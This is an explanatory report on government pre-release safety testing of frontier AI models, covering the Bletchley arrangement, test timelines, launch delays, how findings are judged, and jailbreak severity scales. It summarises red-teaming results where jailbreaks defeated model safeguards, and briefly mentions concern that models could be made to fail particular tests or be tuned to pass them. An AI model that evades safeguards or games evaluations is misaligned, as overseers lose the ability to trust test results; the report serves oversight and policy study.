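# What happens to an AI release when a government safety test finds a risk, and why developers asked for clear rules

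## Government testing before release, and what companies asked in February 2024

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since late 2023, governments have tested some of them before public release. In these pre-release tests, a government body, or another organisation acting for it, tries to establish whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developer's protections against such uses hold. A finding is a result that the testers report as a possible risk, before anyone has decided what to do about it.

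For most of the short history of government testing before release, nobody had said how long a test may take or what must happen after a bad result. Developers raised both questions with the UK government in February 2024. The questions became urgent in June 2026, when a US directive took two Anthropic models offline three days after their launch.

### Who runs the tests, and what they can find

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as having the most advanced programme of this kind inside any government. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, which started with about a tenth of the British budget, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce.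 In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to unreleased models. *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had also agreed to give US officials early access. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which gives it the power to evaluate them, whereas the British and American bodies began with whatever access the companies chose to give.

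UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four techniques for testing models. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow first measure of what a model knows. The results guide red-teaming, in which specialists interact with the model to look for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what a malicious user could do with the model to what they could do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model a browser or other software and measure how far it gets through a long task with little supervision.

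The testers work without access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. British officials asked for the weights in 2023, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. According to TIME, officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface was enough for their planned tests. The tests therefore ran on the companies' own machines, where employees might watch them and adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests, and the testers agreed to keep classified material out of their questions. For instance, a tester can ask for detailed help with a harmless virus and infer what the model could do with a dangerous one.

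These methods produce two kinds of findings, which call for different responses. Capability findings show that the model can do something dangerous if nothing stops it, while safeguard findings show that users can get around its protections, usually with a technique called a jailbreak. A single exercise can produce both. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, they found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that jailbreaks routinely defeated its safeguards.

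When testers find a weak safeguard, the developer can often fix it, for example with a better filter, and ask them to test again. A dangerous capability is harder to remove because it can also be useful. The ability to find software flaws, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers. The response therefore tends to focus on who may use the model and with what safeguards. Both kinds of finding need to be considered together, because a jailbreak matters little if the model has no dangerous knowledge, and a strong capability may be tolerable if the safeguards hold.

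Safeguards have seldom held up under testing. In early work with the company Faculty AI, UK AISI found that basic prompting broke a model's protections immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. Two years later, the task was harder but still possible. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot. If a determined team nearly always finds something, a rule that no model may launch with an open finding would stop nearly every launch, so somebody has to decide which findings should block a release.

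A test that finds no risk does not certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence.

### The Bletchley arrangement

British access to unreleased models goes back to May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded them to let his officials test the models. The following month, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated those words but not the technical details, and Sunak's staff were still working out what they meant.

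The wider arrangement dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. The statement names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Some lists from the time are shorter, such as the one in Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, which has nine companies and omits xAI. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk the day before, but Rappler reported that it was absent from the session on testing and did not join the testing agreement.

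The participants agreed it was important to work together on testing the next generation of models for critical risks to national security, safety and society. They accepted that these tests should take place both before and after a model is deployed, or put into use. Developers remained responsible for running their own safety tests and for the technical means of reducing risks. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. They planned to build the capacity for these evaluations, share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, and develop common standards "in due course".

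The arrangement was not legally binding, and the statement expresses only intentions. It sets no deadline for tests, specifies no consequence for a bad result and places no stated duty on any company to hand over a model. Politicians described the arrangement in stronger terms when they spoke about it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. A week later, in the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a minister described an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called it a game changer. Listeners could reasonably have heard a promise that the statement does not contain, and this difference contributed to disputes the following year.

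The institute was set up as an early warning system. Under the government's founding description, which Pinsent Masons quoted, it would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Developers still decided whether to launch, and nobody wrote down what they should do if the institute gave a warning.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported the day after the summit that Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers founded, had praised Sunak and asked for "clear standards and best practices".

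### The requests of February 2024

Testing began within about three months. On 5 February 2024, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced in *Third progress report* that it had started pre-deployment tests for potentially harmful capabilities. The institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

That same week the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the companies, reported that leading developers were pressing the institute for answers. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed the story in China Daily and named Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms that had agreed to testing. The companies wanted the institute to work faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found faults. In MSPoweruser's summary, *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want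 clearer rules for AI models*, the companies asked which specific tests the institute was running, how long they would last, and how the feedback process would work if a test detected a risk. According to that summary, Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute on robust evaluations and best practices, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

A government spokesperson replied that testing was already under way in close cooperation with developers. The institute would share findings with them "as appropriate", and the government expected them to "take any relevant action ahead of launching" if the institute found risks. Ian Hogarth added on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to governments testing their models before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. But people close to the companies told the newspaper that the firms had no legal obligation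 to change a product or delay a release because of the institute's tests.

Each side accurately described part of the arrangement. The government had an expectation it could not enforce, and the companies had publicly committed to cooperate without anyone specifying what that involved. Both secondary accounts add that the companies had agreed to change their models if the institute found flaws, though Gale says only that they would "potentially" do so. The Bletchley statement gives developers a general responsibility for mitigating risks but does not include that agreement.

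On 9 February, four days after Hogarth's report, the institute published its approach to evaluations, which partly answered the question of which tests it ran. It listed the areas it examined (chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards) and explained that it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was expected to be. It kept the details of its method confidential to prevent manipulation, and it did not specify how long testing would take. The institute addressed consequences by repeating that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions, and it added that its feedback comes with no warranty of accuracy.

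### Why a developer needs the answers

A company that knows which tests are coming can run similar ones itself months earlier, while there is still time to change the model. The institute had a good reason to withhold details, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them without making it any safer. These aims conflict, but probably not completely, because a government can publish the risks it examines and the level of performance that would worry it while keeping the questions secret.

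The length of a test matters because customers schedule their own products around a new model's launch, and competitors are preparing their own models. A developer can plan for a test that it knows will take four weeks, but it can only guess how long an open-ended test will last. In a voluntary scheme, the delay and uncertainty affect only the firms that take part, while a rival that stays out can launch when it likes.

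The feedback process involves the most money and the most risk. "Relevant action" might mean an extra filter, a new round of training, release to fewer customers or no release at all, and the costs of these differ greatly. The government did not say in its reply who would judge whether the action was enough, or whether the institute would test again afterwards. It would also share only the findings that officials thought appropriate, so a developer may learn that a weakness exists without learning enough to fix it. The Bletchley plan to pass results to other countries added to the risk, because a finding made in London could reach governments in a firm's larger markets before the firm had dealt with it.

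Companies cared a lot about the procedure even though they were free to ignore the results. A firm that releases a model despite a government warning has to defend that choice if something goes wrong, and the government was talking that same week of "future binding requirements" for leading developers. The institute had a reason to leave the consequences vague. TIME reported that officials believed keeping good relations with the companies mattered more than confronting them, because the institute depended on them for access. A fixed penalty for a bad result would have given developers a reason not to submit their models.

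### Whether there was access at all

In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies were not submitting their models for testing before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the British institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without allowing time for a British test. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He also said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

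UK AISI responded indirectly in its *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024. In it, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and said that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment. Testing one model is compatible with Politico's account. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as the subject of an early pre-release test. According to two people with knowledge of the matter, the institute found no significant risks in it that were not already known.

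On 28 May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models, which would undermine its mission if true, Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested and, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, whether the institute had asked for any changes to improve safety. It also called on the next government to name developers that had refused access. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes such refusals as contravening the summit agreement. Sunak's speech supports that charge better than the written statement does, because the statement did not oblige any company to hand over anything.

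Access did improve. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30. That month the minister Narayan (2025) told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute still worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* records more recent agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before deployment. In early 2025, however, the institute often did not disclose what it had found or whether a company had acted on it, citing security and intellectual property.

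After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a detailed safety report, a group of British lawmakers wrote to the company. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they asked Google, among other things, to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish exact testing timelines. Without such a definition, a company can release a model to the public as a preview, have it tested afterwards, and still say that the test came before deployment.

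An access agreement establishes that a test will take place. It does not have to specify how long the test may take, what standard the testers will use to judge a result dangerous, or who decides whether the model can be released. It also does not have to specify what follows an adverse decision, or how a developer can get a model released after a government has delayed it or taken it off the market. In February 2024, developers were asking the government to answer several of these questions, and they have since drafted their own answers.

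## How long a test takes and where it falls in a release schedule

Developers asked the UK government in February 2024 how long its tests would take. For the few recent models with published dates, government testers had the model for between three working days and eight days. Preparation, reporting, repairs and a second test also take time between the access agreement and the launch, and a problem found late can delay the launch for longer than the original test took.

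### From the access agreement to the launch

A government first needs an agreement with the developer. One agreement can cover many models, so this step doesn't have to delay each launch. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with CAISI in May 2026 under updated versions of their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

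Terms that the agreement leaves open can delay testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote in its first year, lists what its testers need. They want the version of the model meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also want to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on their own data, and talk regularly with the company's evaluators. A team without the helpful-only version has to spend testing days getting past the model's refusals before it can measure the model's knowledge.

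Security rules and small teams also add delays. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with different levels of access, keeps a named list for each group, and gives every pre-release exercise a code name. These rules protect the developer's secrets but make it harder to bring in a colleague at short notice. A specialist who is still waiting for clearance when the model arrives may miss a week-long test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers, too, may lack people with the time or experience to set up secure access. They suggest common standards, which would leave less to negotiate, and a dedicated liaison at the company.

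The developer then delivers a near-final model, often while still working on it. Late changes are a problem for testers because results from one version may not hold for the next. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar to the one the company will release. This would give testers more time, but the institute described how similar the two must be as an open scientific problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a long testing period makes this problem worse, since a model can change a great deal in a month.

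UK AISI tries to do as much as it can before the model arrives. Its staff design and review the tests in advance and even draft the results report, so that they can start at once. The institute described three levels of testing:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work and some expert red-teaming, and take one to two weeks. They follow when the light tests show a relevant jump in a dangerous ability.
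- Elevated tests involve full red-teaming by experts and sometimes human uplift studies, and can take several weeks. They follow a large jump in ability or a worrying result at the standard level.

The length of a test therefore depends partly on its results, which makes it hard to promise a finishing date at the start. The institute called these levels its "ideal end state", so they seem to describe its plan rather than what it did.

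Some tests now take days of computing time. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test whether a model could break in unaided. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median run times of 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run several copies at once, but if a long run fails for a technical reason, repeating it may take another two days.

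Preparing the test took far longer than running it. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reported that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026). Once models can solve a test every time, it no longer shows which of them is stronger. The institute may need the same staff to build a replacement and to work on the next pre-release exercise.

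Testing also takes longer as safeguards improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking the later one took 40 times as much expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request. A week may therefore be too short to test a new model's safeguards, even if it was long enough for the previous model.

Testers can share interim results, which lets the developer start repairs early. UK AISI did this in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate software. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute attacked the safeguards in repeated rounds and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes. The final report takes longer because the testers have to check their results. The institute estimated that for light tests, checking and reporting could take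 more time than the tests themselves.

The time needed for a fix varies widely. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take remote control of a user's session and impersonate the user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The flaws were partly ordinary software bugs, which engineers can patch without retraining a model. A weakness in how a model recognises dangerous requests may require new training data and a new filter, followed by checks that the filter does not block legitimate users.

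Testers should then retest the model to establish whether the fix works, but they can't always complete this step. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. Because of a configuration problem, the institute could not verify that the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

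### Published durations

Most of the published figures come from system cards, which developers write to describe a new model and its safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates for several releases, and Charnock and colleagues cite others. The table gives the figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Source |
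|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | One week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | A one-week window, with at least two to three days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
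| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window | miclchen |

All of these models are Anthropic's, so the figures may not be typical of other developers. The figures also measure slightly different things, because an access window can include days when nobody is testing.

The dates for Opus 4.5 show how tight a schedule can be. UK AISI tested the model for eight days from 13 November 2025, and Anthropic launched it on 24 November. That left only three or four days for a final report, a fix and a retest, which might have been enough time for a quick software patch but almost certainly not for a new round of training.

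Short windows also limit what testers can conclude, and an outside group with early access may not reach a conclusion at all. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, since they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They compare this with the EU's Code of Practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. miclchen records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

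Less information is available on how long tests took in 2024. miclchen quotes "a number of weeks" for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that phrase does not show how much of the time a government team had. TIME gave no durations for the early British tests of Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Several important tests in 2026 have no published duration. A minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, but did not say for how long. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results appeared about two weeks after the model went on sale, but TRT Haber gave no dates for the test. The government has shown little willingness to publish these details. When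 a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models, Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

### Which government tests first

The Bletchley statement did not set an order for government testing. The British and American institutes have sometimes worked together, as they did on a version of Claude in 2024. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At other times they have tested separately, and the developer has decided who gets the model and when.

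On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

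On 1 September Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without giving UK AISI a chance to test it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the White House request to cover these models as well.

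The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it still received some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. This may be consistent with the US official's description of the policy, because American agencies could have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before the British test began. No public account gives the dates needed to confirm this.

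On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* said American developers could again give the UK early access without going against the administration's wishes. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said the change followed lobbying by Narayan, the UK's AI minister.

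*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer. LBC reported that the White House request was also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If so, the restriction was already in force by 1 September, 40 days before the reversal. Access resumed at least with OpenAI, since the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Because British access is voluntary, a White House request with no published legal order behind it was enough to keep the institute out.

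If a model can find serious flaws in computer systems, testing in sequence lets the first government begin repairing its own systems before more people have access to the model. The second team also receives a version closer to the one the public will use, and can check fixes the developer made after the first test. The main drawback is the added time. If one agency needs seven days and the other eight, testing in sequence takes at least 15 days, while testing in parallel takes eight.

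The second agency also bears most of the risk of delay. If the first review has no deadline, the second agency does not know when it can begin, and a developer with a fixed launch date may release the model before the second test starts.

Parallel testing avoids that problem, but the developer's staff have to support two teams at once and may receive the same finding twice. A joint test reduces the duplication if both governments are willing to share their methods and results, which they may be reluctant to do when the tests draw on classified knowledge.

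### How the date of a finding moves a launch

In a hypothetical schedule, testers receive a model on day 0 and the developer plans to launch it on day 30, which matches the 30-day access window in the US framework of 2026. The testers report a serious flaw in the model's safeguards. The developer needs 14 days to fix it and the testers need seven more to check the fix, so the model can launch 21 days after the report at the earliest.

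| Finding reported | Fix ready | Retest complete | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | Day 23 | Day 30 | Day 30 | None |
| Day 10 | Day 24 | Day 31 | Day 31 | 1 day |
| Day 21 | Day 35 | Day 42 | Day 42 | 12 days |

The flaw and the fix are the same in every row. Reporting the flaw on day 10 instead of day 21 saves the developer 11 days, even if the testers need until day 21 to finish everything else. Interim results therefore matter a great deal to a company, and the total length of a test only partly answers the question developers asked in 2024. But testers have had less time to check early results, so the developer may start work on a problem that turns out to be minor.

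When agencies test one after another, the same kind of delay can occur. Suppose a second agency has to wait until day 14 to begin and reports the flaw on its tenth day of testing, which is day 24 of the schedule. The launch then moves to day 45. If both agencies had started on day 0, the second would have reported the flaw on day 10 and the launch would have moved by one day.

The launch date depends heavily on how long the fix takes and whether it works. If the developer could repair the flaw in one day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, a flaw found on day 21 would still leave time for a seven-day retest before the planned launch. If the first fix failed its retest on day 42, a second round of repair and retesting of the same length would push the launch to day 63.

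The cost of a 12-day delay depends on how soon competitors catch up. If, again for illustration, a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for seven weeks, 12 days is about a quarter of that time. This applies only to a model that would have taken the lead, and a model can keep earning money after it loses first place. The loss would also be smaller if competitors faced similar delays, which a voluntary scheme does not guarantee.

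## How a test result becomes a judgement that a model is risky

A finding delays a launch only if somebody decides that it is serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how other industries make this decision in two separate steps. Analysts estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and decision-makers then compare the estimate with criteria they chose beforehand. According to the paper, frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. A government may therefore have a test result before it has agreed criteria for judging it.

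### Why a score is not a verdict

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking exercises in a pre-release test. If the testers used the helpful-only version, ordinary users would encounter refusals that the testers didn't. If they used the version meant for the public, a low score might mean only that the model refused, in which case anyone with a working jailbreak could still use its hacking ability.

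The result also depends on which exercises testers choose. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Expert red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. When testers use a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, they also have to check with specialists that it is realistic.

Testers can also miss an ability the model has. They try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation, by rewording prompts, changing settings, training the model further or giving it software tools. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker would achieve. It also noted a concern that someone might manipulate future models into failing particular tests.

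Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same exercises they use for scoring, the score will be too high, so the institute uses a separate set for each. The institute also uses language models to grade open-ended answers. It warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

In the same document, published before February 2025, the institute called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification. It still considered them useful for checking companies' claims and improving weak safeguards.

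A model can do well in a test of its safeguards and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may have changed between the two attempts, or the other attackers may have used methods that FAR.AI did not try.

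FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model, which is more useful to a decision-maker than a pass or a fail. The cost was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's searches on the other two models were unsuccessful, so it estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. A well-funded attacker could still afford that, but many casual attackers would probably give up.

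### How often a flagged model is dangerous

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
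| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous. The calculation is (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10). An unflagged model has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose a second team tests the 140 flagged models with an independent, equally accurate test. On average, it would flag 40.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 others. A model that both teams flag therefore has an 81% probability of being dangerous. If the second team clears the model, the probability falls back to 5%, the same as before any testing.

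Officials who act only when both teams flag a model can be more confident that it is dangerous, but they would miss 9.5 of the 50 dangerous models, compared with five if they acted on the first test alone. They could instead hold the release briefly after the first flag and delay it longer only if the second team also flags the model.

A second test is more useful when it is independent of the first. Two teams that use the same exercises on the same early version will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second test always repeated the first result, the probability would stay at 32%. A joint exercise by two governments may therefore be less useful than two independent tests.

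The percentage of tested models that are dangerous matters just as much. If testers reserved the test for models that already looked worrying, and 20% of those were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 69% chance of being dangerous. Nobody has established the real percentages for frontier models, and danger is a matter of degree. Still, the example shows why one worrying result might justify a few days of further checks but not withdrawing a product that customers already use.

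### What to compare a result with

Officials can judge a capability finding by comparing it with a threshold fixed in advance, with models already available, or with the same model's performance when its safeguards are on. These comparisons can lead to opposite judgements. In the hypothetical example below, two models attempt the same hacking exercises at different times, and the threshold is 50%.

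| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with safeguards off | 60% | 40% |
| Against the 50% threshold | Above | Below |
| Best score among models already available | 58% | 15% |
| Score with safeguards on | 5% | 38% |

Model A crosses the threshold, but attackers gain little from it because a similar model is already on the market, and its safeguards block most of the exercises. Model B is below the threshold, but it is far more capable than anything available and its safeguards do almost nothing. Under a rule based only on the threshold, officials would block the release of Model A and allow the release of Model B.

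A fixed threshold is the easiest standard for a developer to plan around. UK AISI wanted to define in advance which results would cross one, and the 2026 US framework uses a threshold on a classified cyber benchmark. But it is hard to connect a score to real-world harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state which attackers they are considering, from novices to advanced hacking groups, and what tools, skills and resources an attack would need. A model that turns beginners into competent hackers may be of no use to an intelligence agency, so the same score may matter for one kind of attacker and not the other.

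Comparing a model with those already available shows what its release would add. Anthropic relied on this comparison in the disputed Fable 5 case, when it reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws. But officials who use it have to choose a baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described that choice as an open question. If each model only has to be close to the previous one, a large increase can build up over several releases. Four releases could each score 10 points higher than the one before without any of them looking alarming, although the total rise would be 40 points.

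The score with safeguards on comes closest to what an ordinary user could do, but it can be misleading on its own because it holds only for the kinds of misuse the testers tried. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, and that government institutes should have access to the unprotected model to verify the companies' claims. If the gap between the two scores is large, safety depends heavily on the safeguards, and a later jailbreak would matter more.

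MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much a system's safeguards weaken under attack. Its testers record how often the system responds acceptably to hazardous requests, repeat the test with publicly known jailbreaks, and subtract the second rate from the first to get the "resilience gap". A system that responded acceptably 95% of the time without jailbreaks and 60% with them would have a gap of 35 percentage points. MLCommons does not treat its benchmark as a final score, and a test using known jailbreaks cannot measure how a system would handle a new one.

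### Safety cases

A developer can combine these results in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular release is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written safety cases.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not give inexperienced attackers significant help in breaking into company networks. It could argue that the model lacks the ability. Reviewers would then want low scores from the helpful-only version and proof that the testers tried hard to raise them. The developer could instead concede that the model has the ability and argue that the safeguards will stop misuse. In that case, reviewers would need red-teaming results, details of how the developer monitors users, and evidence that it can fix new weaknesses quickly. Evidence for one argument doesn't necessarily support the other,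 since a strong filter, for example, doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

Anthropic followed much of this pattern in a report on its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of protections against misuse that it applies to more dangerous models. The report describes the threats the company expects, then its planned safeguards, then red-teaming and automated tests, and ends with a judgement on whether the safeguards are sufficient overall. Anthropic also described how it would keep checking after release that its main conclusions still held.

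A developer waiting on a government's decision benefits mainly because officials can say which claim they reject. If they reject a claim because the evidence came from an earlier version of the model, for instance, the developer can repeat that test without having to argue the whole case again. This would partly answer the companies' 2024 question about feedback.

The drawback is that the developer picks the evidence. A persuasive document can rest on the same incomplete tests as before, and reviewers may not notice what the developer left out. Reviewers need to run some of their own tests, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

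### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Testers nearly always find some way past a model's safeguards, so officials need to know how serious each jailbreak is. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it suspected no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic complained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. It proposed a severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, as an example of an agreed standard.

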